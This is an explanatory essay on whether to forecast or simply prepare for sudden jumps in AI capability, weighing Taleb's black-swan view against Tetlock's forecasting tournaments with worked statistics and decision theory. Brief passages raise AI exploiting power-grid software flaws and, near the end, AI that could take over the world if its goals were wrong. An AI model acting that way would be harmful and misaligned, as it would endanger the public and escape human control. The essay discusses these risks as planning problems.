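# Preparing for unforeseen jumps in AI capability or forecasting when they will come

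## What counts as a discontinuity, a black swan, a forecast and a preparation

Measures of what the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do sometimes climb steadily for years until a new system scores far above the trend. People in governments, companies and research groups who have to plan for such jumps fall roughly into two schools. One follows Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former derivatives trader, who gave the name "black swan" to extreme events that nobody saw coming. Its members hold that nobody can forecast the largest surprises, which look predictable only afterwards, so effort should go into being ready for them. The other school relies on forecasts, even rough ones, because planners need them to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Its best-known defender is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who scores forecasters on real-world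 questions.

Suppose a government worries that AI systems will one day find and exploit flaws in power station software faster than engineers can repair them. It can spend next year's budget on better estimates of when that capability will arrive, using expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and tests of current models. Or it can spend the budget on defences that work whenever the capability arrives, such as separated networks, manual controls and repair crews on call. The money for estimates is lost if they turn out to be worthless, while the defences may address the wrong hazard or be bought years too early.

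Taleb argued one side of a similar choice before a committee of the US House of Representatives, which was looking at a federal office that planned to centralise the measurement of financial risk. His *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects* argued that nobody can measure the risk of extreme events the way one measures a table, and that the financial system needed simple, hard rules and bankers who bear the consequences of their own mistakes. He added that a bad estimate is itself harmful, because people take more risk once they have a number. His evidence was a set of experiments on anchoring, in which people's judgement shifts towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. German judges who rolled dice before sentencing gave sentences 50% longer when the dice came up high. But a poor forecast, unlike a dice roll, may hold some relevant information, so the experiment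 supports a warning about false precision better than it supports giving up on forecasts.

### Sizing a jump

The usual unit for a sudden advance is years. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a research group's guide to finding abrupt progress in the history of technology, the size of a discontinuity is the number of years by which a result came early:

size in years = (new value − value expected from the old trend) ÷ yearly rate of the old trend

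If a record has risen by 2 points a year and stood at 40 last year, the trend puts this year's record at 42. A new system that reaches 72 beats the trend by 30 points, which is fifteen years of progress on top of the year that actually passed. The AI Impacts researchers reach the same figure by converting all the progress since the last record into years and then subtracting the years elapsed. In their example, a measure that had been gaining 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a measure that stands still for a century and then makes up exactly the lost ground does not count as a discontinuity. The group labels jumps of more than ten years "moderate" and jumps of more than a hundred "large".

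The size of a jump in years depends on which trend the analyst fits. Suppose the record in the first example had been growing by 5% a year instead of a fixed 2 points. Both trends predict 42 for this year, but at 5% growth the climb from 42 to 72 takes about 11 years instead of 15. AI Impacts' researchers choose between straight lines and exponentials by judgement, and they call a discontinuity "robust" only when it clearly departs from a well-established trend, not when a point misses a line drawn through sparse or noisy data. To separate a jump from a change of pace, they keep the old rate after one early result and start a new, faster trend only after two in a row.

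This way of measuring doesn't work when there was no earlier progress to extrapolate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a new brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number in the world went from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress in a single step. The researchers set such cases aside. That leaves a gap for AI, because the method can't measure the size of a jump to an ability that no earlier system had to any degree.

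The size of a jump in years also doesn't measure how much it matters. The same page shows that computer chess ratings gained a little over five years' worth of progress at once in 2007, but few people outside chess had reason to prepare for that. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that each produced a robust jump of more than a century's worth of progress on at least one measure, though the list came from a deliberate search for such cases.

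### Black swans and the turkey

A discontinuity is a distance on a graph. A black swan is a matter of who expected what. Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, gave it three attributes:

1. It is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility.
2. It has an extreme impact.
3. People explain it afterwards as though it had been predictable.

The name comes from the old European belief that all swans are white, which every sighting confirmed until Europeans reached Australia.

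*The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) illustrates the first attribute with a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. Each day adds to the turkey's evidence that people care about its welfare, so its confidence is highest on day 1,000, the day before the farmer kills it. The turkey's data were accurate but contained no example of a turkey being killed. The farmer knew the date, so whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. Taleb included this in the wording he gave Congress, which describes black swans as unpredicted "in the eyes of a given observer".

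Taleb advises adjusting to the existence of black swans instead of trying to predict them. One reason is that much of the damage comes from surprise. If anyone in authority had taken the attacks of 11 September 2001 seriously the day before, he argues, airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attacks would not have happened, though he grants that something else might have. Another reason is statistical and rests on fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are frequent or large enough to dominate the average or the total. He also warns against preparing too exactly for the last disaster. After the First World War the French built the Maginot Line along the route of the earlier German invasion, and Hitler's army went round it.

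### Unimagined, undated and ignored events

Talk of black swans runs together three situations that call for different spending.

An unimagined event is one that nobody had in mind before it happened. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, called such events "unknown unknowns" in a 2002 press briefing, and Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) discuss the term alongside Taleb's definition of a black swan. Forecasters can't predict when an unimagined event will happen, because nobody has thought to ask about it.

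An undated event is one that people can describe but whose date they can't predict, such as a large earthquake on a known fault. Seismologists can estimate the probability of one in a given decade, and builders can strengthen houses without knowing the year.

An ignored event is one that some people forecast but that those with the power to act did little about. *Swans Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, an article from the risk managers' association GARP, puts the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster and the COVID-19 outbreak in this group because institutions were aware of the risks but badly protected against them.

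Some specialists use "black swan" for all of these. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, counts unknown unknowns, things that others know but the people at risk do not, and events that somebody judged too improbable to believe in. The last group is a problem for the case against forecasting, because if somebody thought of the event but badly misjudged its probability, better forecasting is at least one of the remedies. Better forecasting does nothing against an unimagined event, and it does little where officials disregard a sound warning, unless a proven track record would make them listen.

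Tetlock doubts that the categories have sharp boundaries. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) went through the black swans in *Global Trends 2030*, a long-range projection by the US National Intelligence Council. The list had pandemics, climate change, nuclear terrorism, cyberattacks and solar storms, all of them familiar, and he called them greyish. His examples of something closer to a true black swan were proof of parallel universes and the discovery of another advanced civilisation in the Milky Way. Events therefore fall on a scale from white through grey to black, and the more warning an event gives, the whiter it is. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, put COVID-19 nearer to white than to black because microbiology textbooks had warned of such a pandemic twenty years before and warning signals rose sharply in the autumn of 2019. They ask what a prudent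 US president would have done that autumn if he had raised his probability of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10%.

A follower of Taleb can answer that warnings are easy to find once people know the outcome. Tetlock supplied some evidence for this in 2015. Experts gathered by the RAND Corporation in the 1960s predicted permanent lunar bases and a single cure for cancer, but missed the internet and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Tetlock also accepted that nobody can readily check a forecaster's accuracy on events with a probability of one in a million or less. For such events, he would start by checking only whether the forecaster's probabilities are coherent. Someone who gives the same probability of a crippling car accident for the next week as for the next year has made a mistake, and others can see it without waiting for the outcome.

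### AGI as a black swan

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, is the obvious candidate for a black swan in this field. If it is one, expert surveys and extrapolations of hardware trends may fail to give even a rough date for its arrival. Adult height is easy to predict within a metre because there are billions of past cases, whereas a breakthrough may happen only once and through a handful of people. Earlier waves of automation would offer no more reassurance about AGI than 1,000 days of being fed offer a turkey about the day it is slaughtered, and the effects of AGI could outweigh those of all other developments in AI. Detailed stories about how AGI will unfold would also deserve suspicion, since adding a detail can never make a story more probable (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). Preparations should therefore cover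 both very early and very late arrival.

Supporters of this view often cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as moonshine a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. They also cite Wilbur Wright. Two years before he flew, he thought powered flight was fifty years away. These stories show that eminent people can be badly wrong about dates, but not how often they are, because people retell the predictions that failed and forget the ones that were about right.

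People who model AGI as a black swan acknowledge a more basic difficulty, which is that AGI is a known unknown. Researchers have a name for it, argue about its date and work towards it, while black swans mostly come from unknown unknowns. On a strict reading, then, AGI can't be a black swan. Udland (2014), in *NASSIM TALEB*, made the point about a bank's regular chart of "Black Swan" risks, saying that an event can no longer be a black swan once somebody acknowledges that it is possible.

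The narrower claim that AGI may have an effect nobody has described is still defensible, because the term covers a wide range of possible systems, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. On this reading, the date of AGI's arrival is unknown, but only some of its consequences may be unimagined. Forecasts of the arrival can therefore be useful even if those consequences can't be forecast.

### How to read a timing forecast

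A timing forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated capability arrives. People usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the capability is as likely as not to have arrived. The 80% interval is more informative. It runs from the forecaster's 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a one-in-ten chance that the capability arrives earlier and a one-in-ten chance that it arrives later.

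AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario project from 2025, gives April 2028 as its central date for artificial superintelligence, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100. Artificial superintelligence here means an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. If the range is read as an 80% interval, there is a one in ten chance of arrival before June 2027 and at least a one in ten chance of arrival after 2100 or never. The range starts ten months before the central date and ends more than seventy years after it, so the central date alone leaves out most of the forecast. The definition matters as much as the dates, because two forecasters with the same view of the technology will give different years if one of them has a more demanding system in mind.

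For a planner with a budget, the useful figure is often the probability that the capability arrives before a defence is ready, rather than the median or the interval. If a defence takes three years to prepare, the planner needs to know the probability that the capability arrives within three years. That probability can be high enough to worry about even when the median is fifteen years away.

A forecaster's 80% intervals should miss one time in five, so a single outcome outside the interval does not prove the forecaster wrong. Only a series of forecasts can show whether the intervals miss more often than that. Taleb describes a different kind of failure, in which the forecaster gave no probability at all to an event that then happens.

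### What preparation can consist of

Preparations differ in how much a planner has to know before paying for them.

| Form | Example | What the planner must know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| General resilience | Backups, spare capacity, practised recovery | Very little about the event | Too thin against a severe or unusual shock |
| Hedging | Insurance, lower debt | Which losses would be ruinous | Nobody sells cover against the event |
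| Defences against named hazards | Locked cockpit doors, a tsunami warning system | What the hazard is and roughly how likely | The hazard takes another route |
| Capability thresholds | A test score that triggers stronger security | What to measure and which level is dangerous | Ability passes the level between two tests |

Hedging protects against fewer risks than it first appears to. *On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns* (2019), a guest article on emerging markets at Econbrowser, calls insurance one of the most efficient tools against risk but argues that black swans are uninsurable. It gives the example that on 10 September 2001 nobody could have conceived of a contract against the next day's attacks. People can still change their exposure to such events, which Taleb calls clipping the tails. For example, an investor with no borrowed money can survive an error that would ruin an indebted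 one, without knowing in advance what the error will be.

Capability thresholds are levels of measured AI ability that trigger protective measures fixed in advance. They are attractive because nobody has to guess a date, but a jump can cross a threshold before the measures are ready. If the threshold is set at 60 on the record that stood at 40 and rose by 2 points a year, it looks ten years away. The system that reaches 72 crosses it within one year, so a protective measure with a lead time of three years comes two years late. Thresholds work without a timing forecast only if tests are frequent and the measures are close to ready beforehand.

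Defences against named hazards depend most on forecasts, and this is where Tetlock and colleagues make their main argument against Taleb. Serious contingency planning quickly becomes expensive, and no government can pre-empt every named threat. Officials must therefore rank the threats, partly by how likely each one seems. A government that pays for cockpit doors before flood barriers has made a forecast, even if nobody wrote down a probability. Taleb prefers general resilience and lower exposure, which need the least ranking of this kind, though officials still have to decide how large a shock these measures should withstand and how much to spend on them.

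## The statistical dispute over forecasting extreme events

A government deciding how large a shock to withstand needs to know how bad an event could get, as well as how likely it is. Taleb's main statistical objection to forecasting tournaments is that someone can estimate the likelihood very well and still have no idea of the damage. He and Tetlock wrote a paper on the subject in 2013, but by 2022 they were on opposite sides of an argument in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, partly over what that paper had meant.

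### Yes-or-no predictions and open-ended exposures

Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguished two things that people call predictions. A binary prediction has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a candidate will win an election. A "vanilla" exposure, a term from options trading, can take many values, such as a company's profit or the number of people a war kills. In their example, a few observers in the early twentieth century saw that the great powers might go to war, but virtually nobody foresaw that the First World War would kill twenty million people (reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*).

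Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, makes the same point with the example of a trader who tells his manager that the market will probably rise, but bets that it will fall. The two positions are consistent. If the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1 point and a 10% chance of falling by 20, it will probably rise, but its average change is a fall of 1.1 points.

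In 2007 the investment bank Morgan Stanley set out to protect itself against a "collapse" in US property prices, but mistakenly treated the collapse as a single event. Its positions would have gained from a mild fall and lost heavily in a severe one. The bank was right that prices would fall, but the fall was severe, and CAIA, an association of investment analysts, puts the bank's loss at $10 billion.

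Tetlock and colleagues read the 2013 paper as recognising that tournaments and the study of extreme risks complement each other. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, read it as saying the exact opposite, at least for fat-tailed quantities, and give this as the reason Taleb refused to take part in the US intelligence community's tournaments. In the 2013 abstract, Taleb and Tetlock wrote that hedging a vanilla exposure with binary bets "can be disastrous", which fits Taleb's reading. They also called binary predictions mathematically tractable and largely immune to black swans, which is a good reason to hold tournaments on them. The abstract does not rule out using a binary forecast alongside a separate estimate of size.

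### What the intelligence tournaments tested

IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournaments. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes four years of contests in which five university-based teams submitted daily probability forecasts on political and economic questions. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won, and its most accurate members became known as superforecasters.

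IARPA wanted questions that would resolve soon, so that forecasters got quick feedback. It also wanted to avoid questions that were too hard, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would rise tomorrow, or too easy, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people tomorrow. The organisers chose questions to which experts gave a probability between 10% and 90%, such as whether the Assad regime in Syria would fall in 2013. Even a question about how many people would die in a naval clash in the South China Sea can be made yes-or-no by asking whether deaths will exceed a chosen number.

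The organisers scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Tetlock and colleagues report that, on more than 400 questions, their programme's average scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of an official control group, rival teams, and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. In *How much better can we get*, a set of slides on the same contests, Tetlock adds that teams of superforecasters predicted events 400 days ahead as accurately as regular forecasters did 150 days ahead.

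This is good evidence that some people can answer yes-or-no questions about the next year or so better than others, and that organisers can find and train them. It doesn't show whether anyone can forecast events with a probability of one in a thousand, because the organisers left such questions out. The Brier score would barely reflect skill on such questions anyway. If two forecasters give 1% and 0.01% to a disaster that doesn't happen, their scores differ by about 0.0001.

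In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, a paper mostly about COVID-19 forecasts, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) called superforecasting a "masquerade". They objected to using tournaments to estimate how probable events of each size are. They recommended extreme value theory instead, a branch of statistics that infers the behaviour of rare extremes from the largest observations on record. Tetlock and colleagues replied that the tournaments had never aimed to do this. They also pointed out that in *The Black Swan* Taleb had praised Tetlock's earlier finding, which also rested on Brier scores, that political experts give poorly calibrated probabilities. If Brier scores can show that experts are bad at this, they asked, why can't the same scores show that other people are good at it? Taleb's defenders could say that failing an easy test is more informative than passing one,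 but that would concede that the test measures something.

### The probability and the expected impact

Let X be the size of an event, say the number of deaths in a disaster, and let K be a threshold, say one million. P is the probability that X exceeds K. G is the expected impact above the threshold, which means the average of X over all possible outcomes, with every outcome below K counted as zero. Taleb and colleagues connect the two in their 2023 paper:

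G = K × P + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The formula comes from splitting every death toll above K into the first million deaths and the excess. The first million deaths occur whenever the toll crosses the threshold, so they contribute K × P to the expected toll. The excess can be cut into thin layers. The layer at height x counts only if the toll exceeds x, which has probability P(X > x), and adding up all the layers gives the integral. A tournament forecaster estimates the probability of exceeding K, but calculating the integral also requires the probability of exceeding every number above K.

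For thin-tailed quantities, multiplying the probability by the size at the threshold gives nearly the same answer as the integral. Taleb calculates that in a normal distribution, G is about 14% larger than K × P at a threshold with a 1% chance of being exceeded, and about 6% larger at a threshold with a chance of one in 10,000.

Fat tails are different. The standard model of one is the Pareto tail, in which the probability of exceeding x falls as a power of x:

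P(X > x) = P × (K/x)^a, for every x above K

The number a is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. At a = 3, doubling the size of the event makes it eight times less likely. At a = 1 it makes it only half as likely. If a is greater than 1, the integral comes to

∫ P × (K/x)^a dx = K × P ÷ (a − 1)

so the second term of G is 1/(a − 1) times the first. Suppose a hazard has a 2% chance of killing more than a million people in a given year. Then K × P is 20,000 deaths a year, and the total depends on the index as follows.

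| Tail index a | Second term relative to the first | G, in expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | half | 30,000 |
| 1.5 | double | 60,000 |
| 1.16 | about six times | about 145,000 |
| 1.1 | ten times | 220,000 |
| 1 or below | infinite | infinite |

A tail index of 1.16 corresponds to the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land. With an index of 1.1, the average event above a threshold K is eleven times as large as K, whether K is a thousand or a million. This is why Taleb says there is no typical collapse or disaster.

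Taleb and colleagues put the index for pandemic deaths below 1, so the last row of the table applies. The infinity comes from the model, since no pandemic can kill more people than there are. If the death toll is capped at eight billion, the index is exactly 1 and the threshold is one million, then G is finite and the second term is about nine times the first. But about half of that second term comes from the layers above 100 million deaths, where there are very few historical cases to learn from.

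### Why skill at P says little about G

If the true index of the hazard in the table is 1.1, G is 220,000. Two forecasters both believe that the index is 1.5. The first correctly puts P at 2% and gets a G of 60,000. The second puts P at 3%, which is 50% too high, and gets 90,000. The second forecaster's estimate of the expected deaths is closer, despite the error in P. With other numbers the first forecaster's estimate would be closer, but here both are too low by more than half because they have the index wrong. No yes-or-no question about the million mark would have tested their view of the index.

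P and G can even move in opposite directions. Taleb shows this with a lognormal distribution, which has many small values and a few very large ones, by raising the uncertainty while keeping the average fixed. If the average and the threshold are both 100, and the distribution's spread parameter rises from 1 to 3, his formulas give a probability of exceeding the threshold that falls from 31% to 7% and an expected impact above it that rises from 69 to 93. He writes that venture capital is like this because a riskier project is less likely to succeed but pays more if it does. An analyst who correctly reports that the chance of a bad year has fallen by three quarters could therefore lead a minister to believe that the expected harm has fallen too, when it has risen.

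But this reversal depends on the threshold. If the threshold in the same example is 1,000, ten times the average, then increasing the spread from 1 to 2 raises P from about 0.25% to 1.6% and G from about 4 to 44. Someone who saw only the rise in P would be right to worry more, but would underestimate how much more. So Taleb and colleagues go too far when they conclude that being good at predicting P "provides no information" on G. When the shape of the tail is known, G is proportional to P, so a 50% error in one is a 50% error in the other. Their conclusion holds when the shape is unknown or changing, as it usually is with rare disasters.

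They also asked what size of event goes with a stated probability P. For a Pareto tail with index a, that size is proportional to P^(−1/a). At an index of 0.5, a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 0.5% is off by a factor of two on the probability and a factor of four on the size. If the forecaster's uncertainty about P leaves enough weight near zero, the expected size is infinite. For someone who considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, this happens at any index up to 1. A better-informed forecaster can have a finite expected size at the same index, so the problem is worst for vague forecasts.

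The average of many yes-or-no outcomes stabilizes quickly, whatever the distribution behind them. With 400 independent questions at even odds, the typical error in the share of "yes" answers is 2.5 percentage points. Averages of fat-tailed quantities stabilize extremely slowly. Taleb and colleagues calculate that at a tail index of about 1.13, the average of 10¹⁴ observations is only as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. As a rule of thumb, they treat anything with an index of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice. Forecasters can therefore build a convincing record on P within a few years, but a comparable record on G would take longer than a lifetime.

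### Whether a tournament could score the tail

A natural remedy would be to ask forecasters for a whole distribution of possible death tolls. Tetlock and colleagues agree that extreme risks need this, along with different scoring rules. They suggest logarithmic scoring, which penalizes forecasters much more heavily than Brier scoring does for dismissing an event that then happens. If a disaster strikes after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and just under 1, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2.

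This remedy has a limit. Brehmer and Strokorb's *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate forecasts by the fatness of their tails, even when forecasters report the entire distribution. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe, as with the Brier and logarithmic scores. For example, replacing one part in a million of a thin-tailed distribution with a very fat-tailed one barely changes the expected score, but it makes the tail fat far enough out. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives a stronger version of the result and concludes that proper scoring rules offer no gain for judging tails.

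Giving extra weight to extreme outcomes can make the problem worse. In the simulations of *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), once the threshold for "extreme" lay beyond every observation in the sample, the weighted scores no longer depended on the data, and the forecast with the lighter tail scored better. A tournament with such a rule would reward people for ruling out a catastrophe that had not happened yet. Organisers can still score the probability of exceeding one fixed threshold if they have enough cases, but the mathematics supports Taleb's position on the shape of the tail.

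### The price of catching more true alarms

Tetlock and his co-authors answered with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people can tell real threats from harmless ones and how readily they raise the alarm. The measure of the first is d-prime, the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence for real threats and the average evidence for harmless ones. They drew two illustrative curves, with a d-prime of 1.0 for superforecasters and 0.5 for regular forecasters, which they call rough approximations of reality.

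| Share of real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

(The exact figure for a d-prime of 0.5 in the middle row would be nearer 69%.)

The false-alarm figures are shares of the harmless cases, so at 84% superforecasters raise the alarm on half of the threats that come to nothing, and regular forecasters on two thirds. Training and selection move people from the right-hand column to the middle one. Choosing a row is a value judgement, which the co-authors leave to policymakers. Someone with Taleb's priorities would choose the bottom row and accept the false alarms. On this view the two programmes don't compete, because better forecasting means fewer false alarms at any level of caution.

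The curves assume the conditions of the IARPA tournaments, where real events were common. If only one of 1,000 candidate threats is real, the middle row implies about 500 false alarms for superforecasters and 670 for regular forecasters, with an 84% chance of catching the real threat. Avoiding 170 false alarms is worthwhile if each response is expensive. But no government can mobilise 500 times, and a government would probably stop listening to the warnings long before then.

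*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyses more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by some 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Taleb's explanation for at least some findings of this kind is that people who seem to overestimate the probability of a rare disaster may be including its severity in the number. With a Pareto index of 1.1, they could inflate the probability elevenfold and still have the expected impact right. It is unclear whether Friedman's officials were doing this. If they were, they still misled any colleague who read the number as a probability and then allowed for severity again.

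Taleb and colleagues reject the framework. They write that the language of false positives suits medicine but not insurance, where the decision depends on the whole distribution of losses. A homeowner doesn't call a fire policy a false alarm because the house didn't burn down. Their argument is fair for protection that people pay for steadily and keep in place, but it fits badly with evacuations, border closures and halts to a technology, which somebody has to order on a particular day in response to a warning.

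### Hidden probability judgments

Taleb and his co-authors admit that people can make frivolous claims about risk. They therefore limit their strictest precautions to systemic risks from fat-tailed multiplicative processes, in which each case of harm causes more cases. Tetlock and colleagues respond that officials must still judge probabilities, because dismissing a frivolous claim means deciding that it is too improbable to act on. Without some way to make that judgement, they argue, anyone who can invent a story of global ruin could veto any technology. Their examples range from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

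Taleb can reply that he sorts risks by mechanism. Diseases are contagious and car crashes aren't, so only diseases can qualify for strict precautions, whatever the probabilities. This rules out many risks with little analysis, but it doesn't help rank those that remain. If two new pathogens both spread multiplicatively and the budget covers a response to only one, their shared mechanism gives no reason to choose one over the other. Comparing expected impacts doesn't help either if the tail index is below 1, because the model then gives infinity for both. Sorting by mechanism also requires someone to judge first how likely it is that a proposed mechanism, such as a runaway reaction in an accelerator, is real.

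Taleb and colleagues approve of how the Dutch build their dykes for extreme sea levels instead of average ones, including extremes beyond the historical record. But whoever chooses a dyke's height accepts some chance that the sea will rise above it. Extreme value theory is a way of estimating that chance. On this point Tetlock's side has the stronger argument, because the choice is between stating the probability and leaving it unstated.

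Tetlock and colleagues' largest concession was that tournaments may not improve estimates of the probabilities of extreme events. They see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their selection and training to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They wrote that nobody had tested whether their methods produce teams that can cope with extreme risks, and that neither camp knows at what point the benefit disappears. Tetlock's side invited extreme value theorists to join new studies, either as forecasters or as the people who set the acceptable level of risk. The publication list of Tetlock (2025) includes the first results of a tournament on existential risks, by Karger, Rosenberg and others, in the same journal as the dispute.

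The exchange ended less usefully, with Tetlock's side challenging Taleb to publish the performance of his investment strategy against market crashes. Taleb and colleagues answered that one track record proves nothing about a mathematical claim, and asked why superforecasters aren't rich if they are so good. They also asked, more usefully, whether refining the estimate of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. Often it wouldn't, because the refinement matters only when the probability at which action becomes worthwhile lies between the two figures, and few decisions are that finely balanced. A move from 1% to 10%, the change that Tetlock and his co-authors imagined for a US president before COVID-19, would affect far more decisions.

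### Dates and damage in AI

Taleb's argument is almost entirely about the size of impacts, but whether an AI system will pass a stated test by the end of 2028 is a yes-or-no question. The Brier score can be used to grade forecasts of it, and organisers can pose dozens of similar questions about different tests and years. Taleb himself counts elections as truly binary, along with whether a patient survives for a stated period. He excludes how long the patient survives, because that can take many values.

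A forecast of how long people will wait for a capability amounts to a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each year, of whether it will have arrived by then. Taleb and colleagues accept that such exceedance probabilities can be forecast even when averages can't. Planners don't need the average waiting time, which may well be useless because a small chance of arrival after 2100 or never can dominate it. The far tail is also less of a problem here than in forecasts of death tolls, since the number of deaths in a pandemic has no practical limit. A planner who fears being caught unprepared is concerned with early arrival, which can't be earlier than today.

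Forecasting AGI also has difficulties that don't come from fat tails. The IARPA questions were short-range, so success on them is weak evidence about forecasts of dates decades away. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can build a track record of predicting it. Taleb and colleagues also complain that words like "war" cover anything from 200 casualties to a million, and "AGI" is at least as vague. A forecast can also affect the outcome. If a warning about 2028 persuades developers to slow down, the capability may come later and make a sound warning look mistaken.

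The size of a jump is also open-ended. If the question is whether the best system will score above 60 by December, scores of 61 and 72 both count as yes, although the second might be fifteen years ahead of the trend. The harm is even more open-ended. Forecasters for the government that fears AI attacks on power station software might correctly put the chance of that capability arriving within two years at 40%. The damage could still range from one plant offline for an afternoon to a national grid down for weeks, depending on how many plants share the same flaw, whether an attack can spread between them, and how fast crews can restore power by hand. Two countries could face the same 40% chance but losses that differ a thousandfold. A bet that paid a fixed sum if the capability arrived would protect either country poorly, as Morgan Stanley's hedge did the bank, because the payout would not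 grow with the damage.

Taleb's own method is not yet much help in estimating that damage. He and his co-authors could estimate a tail index for pandemics because they had a list of 72, and random samples of 30 from the list kept giving an index below 1. AI has no comparable list of past catastrophes. From his side, planners can take the question of whether one failure causes others, which they can investigate for power stations without knowing when a jump in AI capability will come. The forecasters' 40% estimate still helps planners decide when to start building.

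## Decision theory: what to do when the date is unknown

A more precise forecast doesn't help planners who would build the same defences at every probability that experts consider credible. It helps when a difference of a few percentage points can decide whether they build at all. How much the forecast matters therefore depends on what the defence costs, how much harm it prevents and how long it takes to build.

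### When a better forecast changes the decision

Suppose a defence costs 50, in whatever unit the planner counts, and averts a loss of 1,000 if a jump in AI capability comes. It pays for itself once the probability of the jump passes a break-even point:

break-even probability = cost of the defence ÷ loss it averts = 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%

Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 60%. Both estimates are above the 5% threshold, so both forecasters would build. If they argued for a year and settled on 35%, the planner would have lost a year without changing the decision.

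If the defence costs 300, the break-even probability is 30%. The first forecaster would now choose not to build it, since it averts an expected loss of only 100, while the second would build it to avert an expected loss of 600. The right choice now depends on which forecaster is right, so the planner has a reason to find out.

That reason has a price. For a planner who starts at exactly 30%, building costs 300 for certain. Not building costs 1,000 three times in ten and nothing otherwise, which also averages 300. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would build only when the jump was coming, at an average cost of 30% × 300 = 90. Perfect foreknowledge is therefore worth 300 − 90 = 210. With C for the cost, L for the loss and p for the probability of the jump, the general formula is:

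value of perfect foreknowledge = (the smaller of C and p × L) − p × C

| Planner's starting probability | Value if the defence costs 50 | Value if the defence costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 70 |
| 30% | 35 | 210 |
| 60% | 20 | 120 |

These figures are upper limits, because real forecasters make mistakes. In Tetlock and colleagues' illustrative curves, superforecasters catch 84% of real threats but also raise the alarm on half of the harmless ones. A planner who starts at 30% and pays 300 for the defence only when such forecasters raise the alarm has an average cost of about 229, of which 48 comes from jumps they miss. Their advice is worth about 71, a third of the value of perfect foreknowledge. Regular forecasters, who raise false alarms on two thirds of the harmless threats, are worth about 36. If the defence costs 50, neither group's advice is worth anything. The probability of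 a jump is still about 12% even when the superforecasters raise no alarm, so the planner builds the defence anyway.

The size of the loss matters as much as the probability. If the jump could cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even point for the expensive defence drops from 30% to 3%, and the forecasters at 10% and 60% again agree, since both would choose the defence. This is why Taleb's point about damage matters in practice. When losses could be enormous, a defence may be worthwhile at any probability that forecasters seriously propose.

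### Lead time

So far we have assumed that a defence works as soon as someone pays for it. Most defences have a lead time, the time it takes to get them ready. Suppose a clear sign of the jump appears two years before the jump itself. Planners can wait for the sign before starting a measure that takes a month, and it will still be ready 23 months early. If they also wait to start a measure that takes five years, it will be three years late. To have the five-year measure ready in time, they have to start it before any clear sign, based on a rough probability.

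Lead time also changes which forecast the planner needs. If a defence costs 10 a year to run and averts a loss of 1,000, it is worth having in any year when the chance of a jump exceeds 1%. A forecast for the next month or two is enough if the defence takes a month to switch on, but if it takes five years to set up, the planner needs a forecast for the sixth year from now and later. So the slowest measures depend on long-range forecasts, which are the hardest to make well.

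Planners can reduce this dependence by doing the slow parts first. A government that spends a little now to train repair crews and sign contracts for spare transformers may be able to put off the rest of the spending until a warning sign appears, and still finish preparing within weeks.

### Ord's broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord applies this kind of reasoning to transformative AI. He means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that nearly everyone's distribution should be about as wide.

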